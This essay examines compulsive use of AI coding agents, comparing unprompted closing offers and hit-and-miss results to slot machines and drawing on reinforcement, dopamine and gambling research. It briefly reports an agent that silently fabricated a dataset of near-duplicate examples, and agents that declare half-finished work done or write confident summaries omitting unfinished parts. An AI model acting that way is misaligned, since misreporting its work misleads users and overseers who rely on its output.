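# Compulsive use of AI coding agents and the design of their unprompted offers

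## Coding agents, unprompted offers and the claim of compulsion

Since 2025, some software developers have described using AI coding agents compulsively. They keep giving an agent work for hours after they meant to stop, sleep badly, and do the same the next night. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps in answer to a request. Its work often succeeds only in part, and its replies often end by suggesting more work, such as "Want me to add tests?" Many developers compare the experience to playing a slot machine. Some also hold the makers responsible because they believe companies design or train agents to keep people using them.

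The claim of compulsion is hard to assess because people stay up late at the computer for many reasons. Programmers worked through the night long before coding agents existed, and some of what they now build at 3am is useful to them.

### What happens in one turn

In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, the programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as software that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and a coding agent as one that can both write and execute code. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are popular examples. The software sends the user's request to a large language model, along with a list of tools for opening files, changing files and running commands. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again.

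A turn is one request by the user and everything the agent does before it hands control back. Suppose the request is to correct e-mails that show the wrong hour. The agent plans to find the code that formats times, reproduce the error, correct it and check the result. It edits the files, then runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as intended. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and edits again, perhaps several times. Finally it reports what it changed and which tests pass. The developer Armin Ronacher describes much the same sequence in *The Coming Loop* (2026). His sequence ends with the model declaring the work done and Ronacher reviewing it. Some turns take half a minute, while others, according to Ronacher, ran for thirty minutes or more without a human stepping in by June 2026.

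The report may also contain an unprompted offer, meaning any suggestion of further work that the user did not ask for. An unprompted offer at the end of a reply is a closing offer, and a closing offer that hints at something valuable while holding it back is a teaser. The end of a turn is often a stopping point, when a task is visibly finished and the user would naturally decide whether to go on. A closing offer supplies the next task at that moment, and the user can accept it with one word. Thomas (2026) adds in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* that the choices a model presents differ from those a programmer would have come up with alone, so they can lead the work somewhere the programmer would not have taken it.

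### A bug fix that takes three hours

A session is an unbroken run of turns by one person. In this invented session, Ruth, who looks after a climbing gym's booking site, asks a coding agent at 20:40 on a weeknight to correct the hour in the gym's cancellation e-mails. She plans to stop at 21:00.

| Time | State of the work | Next step | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:46 | The e-mails show the right hour | Look for the same fault in the reminder e-mails | The agent, in a closing offer |
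| 20:58 | The reminders are right; a full test run turns up an old failure elsewhere | Repair the old failure | Ruth |
| 21:15 | Every test passes | Gather all the code that handles times into one file | The agent, in a closing offer |
| 21:50 | The code is tidier, but the calendar page no longer loads | Repair the calendar, over four turns | Ruth |
| 22:45 | The calendar loads; the agent offers nothing | Build a waiting list for full classes, an idea Ruth has had for months | Ruth |
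| 23:40 | The waiting list half works; the agent offers to add notifications | Decline and close the laptop | Ruth |

Ruth continued for two hours and forty minutes past the stopping time she had set. How much of that overrun can be attributed to the agent depends on the method of counting. The agent proposed two of the five continuations, and those two took 47 of the 174 minutes after the original fix. The total rises to 102 minutes if it includes the calendar repair, which was needed only because a change that the agent offered and Ruth accepted had broken the calendar. The waiting list was Ruth's own idea, at a stopping point where the agent had proposed nothing.

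Real tasks grow in similar ways. daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, summarises the case of a developer who was adding a post editor to the app RocketSim and kept sending one more prompt. The resulting pull request (a set of changes put forward for review) was 13,758 lines long, hard to review, and broke things that had worked. The developer started the feature again and copied the useful parts across in small pieces.

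People who describe long prompting sessions disagree about whether they chose to continue. *Just one more prompt*, a newsletter essay that collects other developers' stories, describes repeated choices: "You decide forty separate times to keep going for five more minutes." *The dopamine loop behind every AI prompt*, a first-person account of a quick check that turned into a long run of prompts, describes none: "I kept going. I never decided to stop." If people do make many small decisions, a well-placed pause might change some of them. But if they continue without deciding to, the accepted offers in an agent's log should not be counted as consent.

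### Who compares agents to slot machines

No single person seems to have originated the comparison. The app developer Peter Steinberger used it in *Just One More Prompt*, a talk to a London meetup named Claude Code Anonymous. Steinberger described trying and failing to control a "slot machine addiction", texting friends at 4am and finding them awake, and building an app to reach coding agents by phone, then recognising it as "better access to my drug". Steinberger also expressed delight throughout the talk. After burning out following the sale of a company in 2021 and barely touching a computer for three years, Steinberger was now having a blast.

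Ronacher's essay *Agent Psychosis* (January 2026) describes two months of excessive prompting without proper sleep. Ronacher felt great about many of the resulting tools, but later found that some did not work as hoped and others went unused. Ronacher nonetheless calls agents a huge productivity boost, and mentions addiction and dopamine but never gambling. Thomas drew the comparison to gambling later that month, interpreting Ronacher's unused tools as losses that had felt like wins.

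By February the comparison was common enough that Steve Yegge, a veteran developer and agent enthusiast, credited it to "many" others. Yegge's post "The AI Vampire", quoted in LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026), likens each prompt to pulling the lever for a random reward. Yegge reports suddenly falling asleep after long sessions and regrets helping to set unrealistic standards for the industry.

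Quentin Rousseau, co-founder and technology chief of the software company Rootly, followed in March with an essay called "One More Prompt", which attributed the pull to unpredictable rewards. In Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026), Rousseau says that he could not sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed a doctor to prescribe sleep medication. He also says that the tools are designed to be addictive, but his insomnia is not evidence of what their designers intended. The engineer Vicki Boykis (2026) uses the same image for a different worry, that generating code by default erodes a programmer's skills.

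LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, has collected the widest range of accounts. Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that nobody orders him to work late: "I can't get myself to get up from the computer." Doug Sims, an engineer at Paramount, enjoys the work and feels more productive than ever, but he plans his weekends around it and then loses them. LeadDev's *The “just one more prompt” era is here* (2026) draws on nearly a dozen developers, several of whom had badly disrupted their sleep. One of them, a security architect named Chuck, naps in his car during the working day. Bhavin Sheth, who founded a software company, explained why developers now keep going: "Earlier, you'd stop because you got stuck." Rebecca Koniahgari, a technical lead, made a similar point in LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026). She said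 that every problem now has an immediate next step, and that stopping gets harder the more progress a person sees.

Some of these developers managed to stop. Sheth found that a hard stop time helped. Naz Avo, another founder, had been skipping sleep and missing friends for a couple of months before he adopted a rule, "Laptop closed by 6pm, no exceptions", and he says his work improved. Avo's habit was milder than the word "addiction" suggests, since a simple rule was enough to control it. Steinberger's account fits the word better, because he describes failing to regain control.

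Jiralerspong (2026), in *Chasing the Karpathy Peak (and Falling Off Slop Cliff)*, describes an AI researcher who checks the agent's work less and less as the pace rises from one experiment a day to ten. The results beat the standard method by 15%. When a friend asks which dataset the experiments used, it turns out that the agent, unable to get the real data, had made up 1,000 examples, only five of them distinct. Jiralerspong says that something very similar happened to him, and compares the state to drunkenness, in which people feel more capable as they become less so.

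### Why the accounts cannot show how common this is

Developers who stop using an agent at the end of the workday have no reason to write an essay about it, and reporters have little reason to quote them. These accounts therefore describe individual cases but don't show what share of developers they represent. LeadDev gathered some of its comments with a leading question, asking readers whether developers were working longer hours because AI coding had become addictive.

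The best-known people to describe their own compulsive use are also unusual. Several run companies or write for large audiences, and Rousseau thinks founders are more prone to compulsion than others. The accounts are not independent either. Ronacher credits "Peter", with a link to Steinberger's website, for getting him hooked. Once the slot machine had become the standard comparison, later writers could use it for experiences they might otherwise have described differently.

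*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes calmer use. It reports that nine of 13 experienced developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made, and that participants enjoyed the collaboration. Its sample is also too small to establish how common compulsive use is, and observing developers at work reveals little about what they do late at night. The personal accounts do establish that some people feel this compulsion, that it can make them lose sleep for months, and that it often comes with real pleasure and output.

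### What counts as compulsive use

Compulsive use is use that continues against a person's own considered intention and despite harm to them. This is a working definition, not a medical diagnosis. A considered intention is a plan that someone makes with a clear head and would still endorse the next morning, such as Ruth's plan to stop at nine. That plan still counts even though she said yes to the agent at 21:15. Harm can mean lost sleep, neglected friends, or work that suffers. Ruth's single evening meets the first condition but barely meets the second. If she set the same limit every night for a month, missed it every night and came to work exhausted, she would meet both.

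Heavy use, unlike compulsive use, does not conflict with what the person intends. Someone may work with an agent for twelve hours, think it over the next day and want to do it again. There are ordinary reasons to want that. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of some 200 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% said that agents made coding more enjoyable. Heavy use can still be harmful without being compulsive, as overwork can.

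Dependence on a tool means that a person can no longer work well without it. Ronacher describes newcomers who lose their abilities when their subscription hits its usage limit, and teams that may lose the ability to understand their own code without a machine. That is a serious vulnerability, but it concerns what happens when the tool is unavailable. A developer who cannot write a line without an agent may still have no difficulty stopping work at five every day.

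The problem in Jiralerspong's story is overtrust in output, a mistaken belief about its quality. Overtrust can occur without compulsion and may even shorten a session, since a person who wrongly believes the work is finished has a reason to stop. Compulsion can also occur without overtrust, as when someone checks every line with suspicion but is still unable to stop working.

Of the states that resemble compulsion, pleasant absorption is the easiest to mistake for it, because people lose track of time in both. Psychologists call this absorption flow, a state of full and energised concentration in which a person's skill matches the challenge. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a qualitative study of "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and leave the code to AI, found that flow and joy were central to the experience. Thomas objects that gamblers feel absorbed too. She cites Mihaly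 Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who formalised flow, on "junk flow", which starts as flow and becomes an attachment to something that no longer makes the person grow. Working with agents may not produce much flow anyway. A participant in the research for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) distinguished flow from momentum, the sense of making progress, and said of agents that "Flow can decrease while momentum increases."

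*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, recorded the brain activity of 11 people in two 20-minute sessions each, one with an agent that edited files itself and one with a chat assistant whose proposals they applied by hand. With the agent, a measure of how strongly people lean towards an activity stayed near neutral, even when they worked on their own projects, and mental load was if anything higher. This is evidence against the idea that agents are compulsive for everyone who uses them. It is weaker evidence about people like Steinberger, since the researchers scheduled the sessions and decided when they ended. The study also linked agents to higher trust, but each participant rated trust only once, after both sessions, so the ratings cannot isolate the effect of the agent.

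Three questions are therefore open. The first is whether the loop of request, uncertain result and further offer produces compulsion by itself, or whether novelty, ambition and pressure at work explain the late nights. Sims expects the ill effects to ease as the excitement fades, which would favour novelty. The second is whether training selects for replies that keep people going. Thomas argues that it does, because companies tune models to give answers that people like and come back for, but a reply can also please someone by finishing the job. The third is what evidence would settle the first two. A log of Ruth's session would record the hours and the accepted offers, but not that she had meant to stop at nine, or what she would have done at 20:46 if the agent had simply reported that the e-mails were fixed.

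## Unpredictable results and fast repetition

People who compare coding agents to slot machines usually mean that the agent sometimes solves the problem at once and sometimes fails, the user cannot tell which will happen, and another try takes only a sentence. Two essays by developers describe this in terms from animal psychology. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* equates hit-and-miss results with a "variable reward schedule" and warns that such schedules cultivate addiction. *The Slot Machine* says that an agent session is "structurally the same reinforcement schedule" as a slot machine. Both claims rest on experiments with animals and assume that the results apply to a person who is getting real work done.

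### Schedules of reinforcement

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which of an animal's responses earn a reward. Until about 1930, the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave rats food for every press of a bar or for none. Then, one Saturday afternoon, he ran short of food pellets, which he made by hand. So he began to reward only the first press after each minute, and was surprised that the rats pressed more.

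In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) studied fifteen such rules, mostly with pigeons that pecked a key for food. Their automated equipment ran day and night and recorded about a quarter of a billion responses over more than 70,000 hours. Changing the schedule altered a bird's behaviour so much that they used no statistics and judged by eye when the behaviour had settled.

On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of responses, such as every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, the required number changes unpredictably around an average. Both produce fast responding, but Macmillan's *Schedules of Reinforcement and Response Patterns*, a textbook chart drawn from Skinner's data, shows that animals pause after each reward on a fixed ratio and hardly pause on a variable one. This is probably because the next reward on a fixed ratio always takes the full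 number of responses, while on a variable ratio it could come with the next response. A person at a computer might use that pause to get up and leave.

The schedules also differ in how long an animal keeps responding after the food stops. Psychologists call the gradual fading of an unrewarded response extinction, and the textbook publisher Lumen Learning describes the variable ratio as the schedule most resistant to it. Probability suggests one reason. For an animal that has received food for every peck, the first empty peck is a change. If each peck has a one-in-ten chance of producing food, twenty pecks in a row will all produce nothing about 12% of the time, so twenty empty pecks are weak evidence that anything has changed.

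### Why uncertainty might be addictive

Persistence in pigeons differs from addiction in people. Zack, St. George and Clark (2020) try to connect the two in *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction*. They ask why gambling can become addictive when a warm bath presumably cannot, though neither puts a drug in the body. They answer that the reward in gambling is uncertain.

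Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that helps direct effort towards rewards. Dopamine cells respond strongly to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Once an animal learns that a light reliably predicts fruit juice, the juice itself no longer produces a burst of activity in these cells. Addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, so the burst continues however familiar the drug is, and anything associated with the drug can keep getting more attractive. An uncertain reward might have a similar effect without a drug because, as *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* points out, learning cannot reduce the prediction error to zero when rewards depend on chance.

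The size of that remaining error is easy to calculate. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let *p* be the chance of success. The best forecast is then *p*. A success beats the forecast by 1 − *p*, and a failure falls short of it by *p*. The average squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*),

which is also the variance of the outcome. It is zero when success is impossible or certain, and it peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. At a 0.9 chance of success it is down to 0.09.

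Zack and colleagues describe an experiment on monkeys that found a similar pattern in the brain. The monkeys saw pictures that each signalled a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of juice. When the outcome was uncertain, their dopamine cells became steadily more active while they waited, and most of all at 50%. The activity was greater still when the amount of juice also varied. Later work suggests that this effect may require a signal of how soon the reward will come. The monkeys' behaviour did not match this dopamine activity, as they licked the spout more when juice was more likely, not when it was more uncertain.

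The theory has better behavioural support in rats. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reports that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more than a cue followed by a reward every time. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* cites an experiment in which animals that had received unpredictable rewards later took more risks than animals rewarded after a fixed number of responses. These results show that uncertainty can increase motivation, but not that it makes people continue against their own intentions. Zack and colleagues acknowledge that most uncertain activities in daily life are not addictive, which they explain partly by need. A food cue attracts a hungry animal far more than a full one, and a gambler in debt has a stronger reason to chase a large win.

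### How speed changes the effect

In 2023 two of those three authors extended the account to online shopping, social media, video games and pornography. They argued that the effect of variable rewards also depends on how often a person encounters them and how quickly the person learns each result. A weekly lottery is as unpredictable as a slot machine, but it gives one result a week, while a slot machine at six seconds a spin gives 600 an hour.

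Evidence from gambling supports a role for speed. In *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game* (2021), researchers gave people £4 to play a commercial roulette game, and slower play reduced their spending. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026) also note in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* that the most addictive gambling products tend to be faster.

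A coding agent that takes five minutes per turn gives twelve results an hour, one-fiftieth as many as the slot machine. Someone who watches the agent work sees more results, because tests pass and fail along the way. If the pull of gambling depends on fast repetition, coding agents should have a much weaker pull.

Natasha Dow Schüll's fieldwork suggests another reason why speed matters. She spent fifteen years studying slot machine players in Las Vegas for the book *Addiction by Design*. According to the summary in *The Slot Machine*, she found that experienced gamblers played to stay in what she calls the machine zone, rather than to win. In this trance, their worries faded and they lost track of time. Some continued until they were physically exhausted. On this view, the prize matters mainly because it lets the player continue, and anything that breaks the rhythm makes the game less absorbing.

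*The Slot Machine* describes the same state. Its author built a website with an agent in one sitting of four or five hours, and looked up at 2am feeling neither tired nor finished. The site was good, but the last hour had produced little, which the author attributes to chasing the feeling of the third hour. A half-hour wait for the agent would interrupt this rhythm. Fieldwork like Schüll's shows what heavy players seek, but it cannot separate the effect of uncertain wins from that of speed, solitude or the wish to escape.

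### What a study of social media adds

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether ordinary software use follows the laws of reward learning. They treated posting as a response, like an animal's lever press, and each "like" as a reward. In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. In a simple version, the effort is *C*/*τ* for a gap of length *τ* between posts, where *C* reflects how much effort posting takes. The loss from waiting is *Rτ*, where *R* is the average rate of reward. The gap that minimises the total is √(*C*/*R*), so people should post sooner when rewards are richer or posting takes less effort. Quadrupling *R* halves the best gap, as does cutting *C* to a quarter.

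The data covered more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. When the estimated reward rate was high, gaps between posts were about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18% shorter on the forums. The researchers also ran a 25-minute experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Gaps were 10.9% longer in the half with fewer likes.

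The number of likes varied over an equally wide range in both halves of that experiment, so both were equally unpredictable and only the average changed. The result is good evidence that people repeat an action faster when it brings more reward, but it doesn't provide evidence that uncertainty itself drives them. Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not establish whether heavy social media use is addictive.

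*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) found that reward only partly explains posting. The study covered 2,696 Twitter users and added a habit component to the model, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. The combined model fitted the data better than Lindström's. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit, and neither habit nor reward learning was significantly linked to wellbeing. If coding agents work the same way, the heaviest users may be the ones whose prompting depends least on the latest result.

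Habit also complicates the slot machine comparison. Van Timmeren and Clark point out that habits may form more easily when outcomes are predictable, so the uncertainty of gambling could make them harder to form. They add that other rewards of gambling, such as excitement or escape from distress, come predictably with every bet. They judge the research inconclusive. It therefore remains possible that more reliable agents would make prompting more automatic.

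### The odds for a coding agent

Suppose that each turn has a 0.25 chance of solving a problem and that the turns are independent. Success then takes 1/0.25 = 4 turns on average, as many as Ruth needed to repair the calendar page. A quarter of runs succeed on the first turn, while 0.75⁸, or about 10%, still have not succeeded after eight. If the chance really is constant, the ninth turn after eight failures has the same 0.25 chance of success as the first.

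The table extends the calculation to an hour of prompting. The last column shows the variance of the number of successes, a rough measure of how much unpredictability the user encounters.

| Chance of success per turn | Minutes per turn | Turns per hour | Successes per hour | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 12 | 10.8 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
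| 0.9 | 30 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

If uncertainty creates the pull, an agent should become slightly harder to leave when its success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and much easier to leave when it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The model of Lindström and colleagues instead implies that people should prompt faster after the rise from 0.5 to 0.9, because they get 80% more successes. Under both accounts, longer turns should weaken the pull because they reduce both successes and variance per hour. However, a longer turn may deliver a larger reward, and a user who runs several agents at once still gets frequent results.

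In explaining why stopping has become harder, Bhavin Sheth and Rebecca Koniahgari both say that success keeps people going, which fits the reward-rate account better. Stories of compulsive prompting also multiplied from 2025 to early 2026, while agents were becoming more reliable. This counts somewhat against a simple uncertainty theory, although the number of people using agents grew over the same period and would have produced more such stories anyway.

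### Reliability and longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success varies with task length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. They can also use a stricter threshold, such as 80%, for work that needs more reliability.

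*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At a doubling every four months, the time horizon grows eightfold in a year. A developer who still asks for jobs that models completed only half the time a year ago should therefore see far fewer failures and, on the uncertainty account, should feel less of a pull.

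Developers can also respond by setting harder tasks. At the time horizon, the chance of success is 0.5 by definition, which is where the variance peaks. Someone who always sets the hardest task the agent might manage will therefore stay near maximum uncertainty however good the agent becomes, and only the length of the turn will change. If the theory is right, the people who feel the pull most in late 2026 should be those who attempt ambitious work in small, quick steps.

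Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Agents may become dependable at fixes that a test can confirm while remaining unpredictable at designing a page or structuring a large program. These figures can show how the chance of a good result has changed, but not whether the urge to keep prompting has weakened, because none of them measures how often people prompt or when they stop.

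### When another try is worth it

Trying again many times can look compulsive and still make sense. If a success saves *V* minutes, a try takes *c* minutes, and the chance of success is *p*, another try saves time on average as long as *pV* is greater than *c*. Suppose a working solution would save 60 minutes and each try takes 5. The break-even chance is 5/60, or about 0.083. At a 0.25 chance, a try takes 5 minutes and saves 15 on average.

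A developer who has failed eight times under these conditions has lost 40 minutes but should still try again, because the next attempt offers the same average gain of 10 minutes. About 3% of such runs need more than twelve tries and take more time than they save, even though each try was worth making on average. A dozen failed prompts in a row in a log are therefore not enough to show compulsive use.

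The conclusion changes if failures are evidence that the agent cannot do the job. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the agent can do the job at all, and that if it can, each try has a 0.25 chance of success. Her first try then has a 0.125 chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the agent cannot do the job, so the chance for the next try falls to 0.107, then 0.090, then 0.074 after the third failure. That is below break-even, so she should stop there. If she treated every failure as bad luck, she would go on much too long.

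Whether a try is worthwhile also depends on the time of day. If Ruth counts each minute past her bedtime as three, a five-minute try counts as 15 minutes, and the break-even chance rises to 0.25. A try that was clearly worth making in the afternoon now only breaks even. The benefit can shrink too, since saving an hour on a feature that nobody needs is worth very little.

Slot machines fail this test by design. Harrigan and Dixon (2009) obtained design documents for machines in Ontario through freedom-of-information law and found that machines that look identical can have very different payback percentages. The payback percentage is the share of all bets that a machine returns to players in the long run, and the rest is the house edge. At a payback of 90%, players lose an average of $10 for every $100 they bet. The agent that returns 15 minutes for every 5 has a payback of 300%. Agents have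 no built-in house edge, but their payback falls below 100% when a task is beyond them or when repairing their mistakes takes more time than they saved.

Another difference is that a developer's skill affects the result. A random number generator decides a slot machine spin regardless of what the player does, whereas a developer can describe the problem better, split it up, or fix the last part by hand. This freedom also makes it easy to learn false lessons. If a person changes the wording after every failure, the eventual success will always follow some change, which then looks like the cause. *Some thoughts on LLM coding* warns of this kind of superstition and advises distrust of prompting tips without published data.

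These differences considerably weaken the analogy. James and Tunney (2017), in *The need for a behavioural analysis of behavioural addictions*, warn that findings about gambling may not generalise to other activities because the schedules may not be comparable. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* similarly notes that feedback on social media is variable, but that public evidence does not show that platforms implement a variable-ratio schedule. Agents' results also vary without anyone arranging it, because models make mistakes. Even *The Slot Machine*, which insists on the analogy, describes the schedule as accidental.

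A reward can be real and still be hard to stop pursuing, like the food that kept the pigeons pecking. Zack and colleagues expect their account to hold for all forms of gambling, including blackjack, where skill matters. Near misses, which are failures that look close to a success, may also keep someone going when the odds no longer justify it. Researchers could distinguish a habit from a sensible bet by testing whether people stop once they no longer value the result. Van Timmeren and Clark found no study that had applied such a test to people with gambling disorder.

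## Partial successes and misjudged progress

The break-even calculation for another try assumes that the developer knows how the last one turned out. Often they don't, because an agent can return code that runs but does the wrong thing, or report that a half-finished job is done. Gambling researchers have studied two similar outcomes, the near miss and the loss disguised as a win, which pays back less than the bet but looks like a gain. Good evidence shows that players react to disguised losses as if they had won, but the evidence that near misses keep people playing is much weaker.

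### Losses disguised as wins

On a traditional slot machine, the player bets on one line of symbols. Newer machines accept bets on 20 or more lines at once. A player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as it does for a real win.

In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) tested how regular gamblers react to such outcomes. They installed a simulator in a real slot machine cabinet at a casino in Ontario and hid a sensor under the spin button, because players press harder after an exciting result. Each gambler played 250 spins on a 20-line game and 250 on a one-line game. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games paid back 92.4% of the money bet.

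| Outcome | Spins in the 20-line game | Spins in the one-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 168 | 237 |
| Less than the bet back (disguised loss) | 49 | 0 |
| Small win | 21 | 2 |
| Large win | 12 | 11 |

The 20-line game celebrated 82 spins and the one-line game only 13, although both cost the player the same overall. The 136 gamblers in the analysis pressed the button harder after a disguised loss than after a plain loss, and about as hard as after a small win. About 76% preferred the 20-line game. Disguised losses may not fully explain this preference, because the 20-line game also had more real wins (33 against 13).

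Two earlier experiments by the same group gave similar results. In one, novices' skin conductance, which rises when excitement makes people sweat slightly, responded as strongly to disguised losses as to wins. In the other, players got back 2 cents on either a 1-cent or a 20-cent bet. They paused for about as long after losing 18 cents as after winning 1 cent, and longer than after losing the whole bet.

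The celebration seems to cause at least part of this. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, replaced the winning sounds after disguised losses with negative ones. Players then reacted to them more as they did to losses, and in some circumstances gave lower estimates of how often they had won.

It is less clear whether disguised losses make people play for longer. The 2017 experiment fixed the number of spins, so it could not measure this. The researchers did ask players about "dark flow", their name for the absorbed state that Schüll calls the machine zone. Gamblers with more severe problems reported more of it, with a correlation of 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the one-line game. The difference was statistically significant, but the one-line game had no disguised losses, so something else must account for most of the link between problem gambling and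 dark flow. Dark flow was also correlated with symptoms of depression, which led Dixon and colleagues to suggest that some people play to escape a low mood.

### Near misses

Two cherries and a lemon are a near miss on a slot machine that pays for three cherries. Each spin is random, so a near miss doesn't help predict the next one. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses might still encourage people to keep playing. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviewed the experiments since then and found inconsistent support for this idea.

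In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare showed different groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45% of spins. They then removed both wins and near misses and counted how many more times people played. The 30% group averaged 10.3 more spins, against 5.9 and 6.7 for the others. But results within that group varied so widely that a few very persistent players could have raised its average.

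An experiment by Côté and colleagues has a different flaw. After the wins stopped, people who still saw near misses played for longer than people who did not. In the earlier phase, however, a near miss had come before every win, and nine of the 12 near misses had been followed immediately by one. Players therefore had good reason to treat a near miss as a sign of a coming win, which it is not on a real slot machine. Other researchers ran three experiments based on earlier positive studies and found an effect in only one. An analysis of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino found no effect.

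Pisklak and colleagues also ran their own tests, first with people who paid 5 cents per play and won 40 cents on about a fifth of plays. After 300 plays the wins stopped without warning and were replaced by either near misses or less win-like patterns. Near misses did not significantly change how long the 178 people who got that far kept playing. Two experiments with pigeons found no significant difference either. In a final experiment, even a signal that had reliably come before food did not make pigeons persist once the food stopped. Tests of this kind may therefore be too insensitive to detect a near-miss effect, which weakens the negative results as well.

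*The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found near misses more arousing, motivating and frustrating than ordinary losses, and 10 of 11 studies linked them to large skin responses. But a player can feel a stronger urge to continue and stop anyway. Some later work, such as *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, still repeats the claim that near misses on 30% of spins prolong play, but an account of compulsive prompting should not depend on that claim.

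### What these outcomes look like in code

Suppose a job would take a developer 60 minutes by hand. An agent delivers a version in 10 minutes and reports that everything works, which feels like a success. The developer then finds faults that take 90 minutes to repair, so the job takes 100 minutes, 40 more than it would have by hand.

| What the developer has after 10 minutes | Further work | Time saved or lost |
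|---|---|---|
| Correct code | None | 50 minutes saved |
| Code with small faults | 20 minutes of repair | 30 minutes saved |
| Code with serious faults, which the developer repairs | 90 minutes of repair | 40 minutes lost |
| Code with serious faults, which the developer discards | 60 minutes by hand | 10 minutes lost |

The last two rows start from the same bad code. A developer who recognises at once that it is not worth repairing can delete it and lose only 10 minutes. Repairing it instead adds 30 minutes to the loss.

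The agent can still save time on average despite an occasional loss of this kind. If the code has serious faults with probability *q* and is otherwise correct, a developer who always repairs it needs 10 + 90*q* minutes on average. That is less than the 60 minutes needed to write it by hand as long as *q* is below about 0.56. A developer who always spots bad code immediately and starts again by hand needs 10 + 60*q* minutes on average, so the agent saves time as long as *q* is below about 0.83.

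The loss can be hard to notice. Code may run without an error message and still give wrong answers. A test may check that an export produces a file but not check the figures in it. The agent may write a confident summary that leaves out the part it never finished. Other losses are obvious, as when Ruth's calendar page would not load. A program that passes eleven of twelve tests looks more like a near miss.

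Passing tests can be poor evidence that the work is done. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from software projects and grades their fixes with tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes. According to The Decoder, four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many rejections were for code that did not work properly rather than poor style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure may be too pessimistic for current agents in normal use. But newer models still fall short on some complete tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

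Developers often complain about partial success. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents the programming Q&A site's survey of more than 49,000 developers. ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) reports that 66% named "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% named time-consuming debugging of AI code. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46% in a year. The 66% is a share of developers, not of pieces of code, and Our World in Data cautions that respondents to these surveys are not a random sample. The survey shows that partial success is a common experience, but not how often it misleads anyone, because people who complain that code is almost right have noticed that it is wrong.

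### Thomas on false flow and control

In Csikszentmihalyi's definition, flow requires clear signs of how well a person is doing and a match between skill and challenge. Thomas argues that vibe coding often lacks both. People may discover only weeks or months later whether the code is any good, and they can't easily tell whether their skill matches the task. The amount of code and the agent's visible activity feel like progress, much as a slot machine's sounds feel like winning. She adds that people overestimate their control over the result, as roulette players do when they invent systems for predicting the wheel.

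Her point about unclear feedback is well supported, since code can pass its tests and still have serious faults. It applies mainly to code that nobody reads, which is how she defines vibe coding. A developer who inspects and tries out each change can find many faults within minutes.

The comparison with roulette is less convincing, because a developer's skill affects the result. Developers may still overestimate how much their instructions matter, but Thomas gives no measurement of this error.

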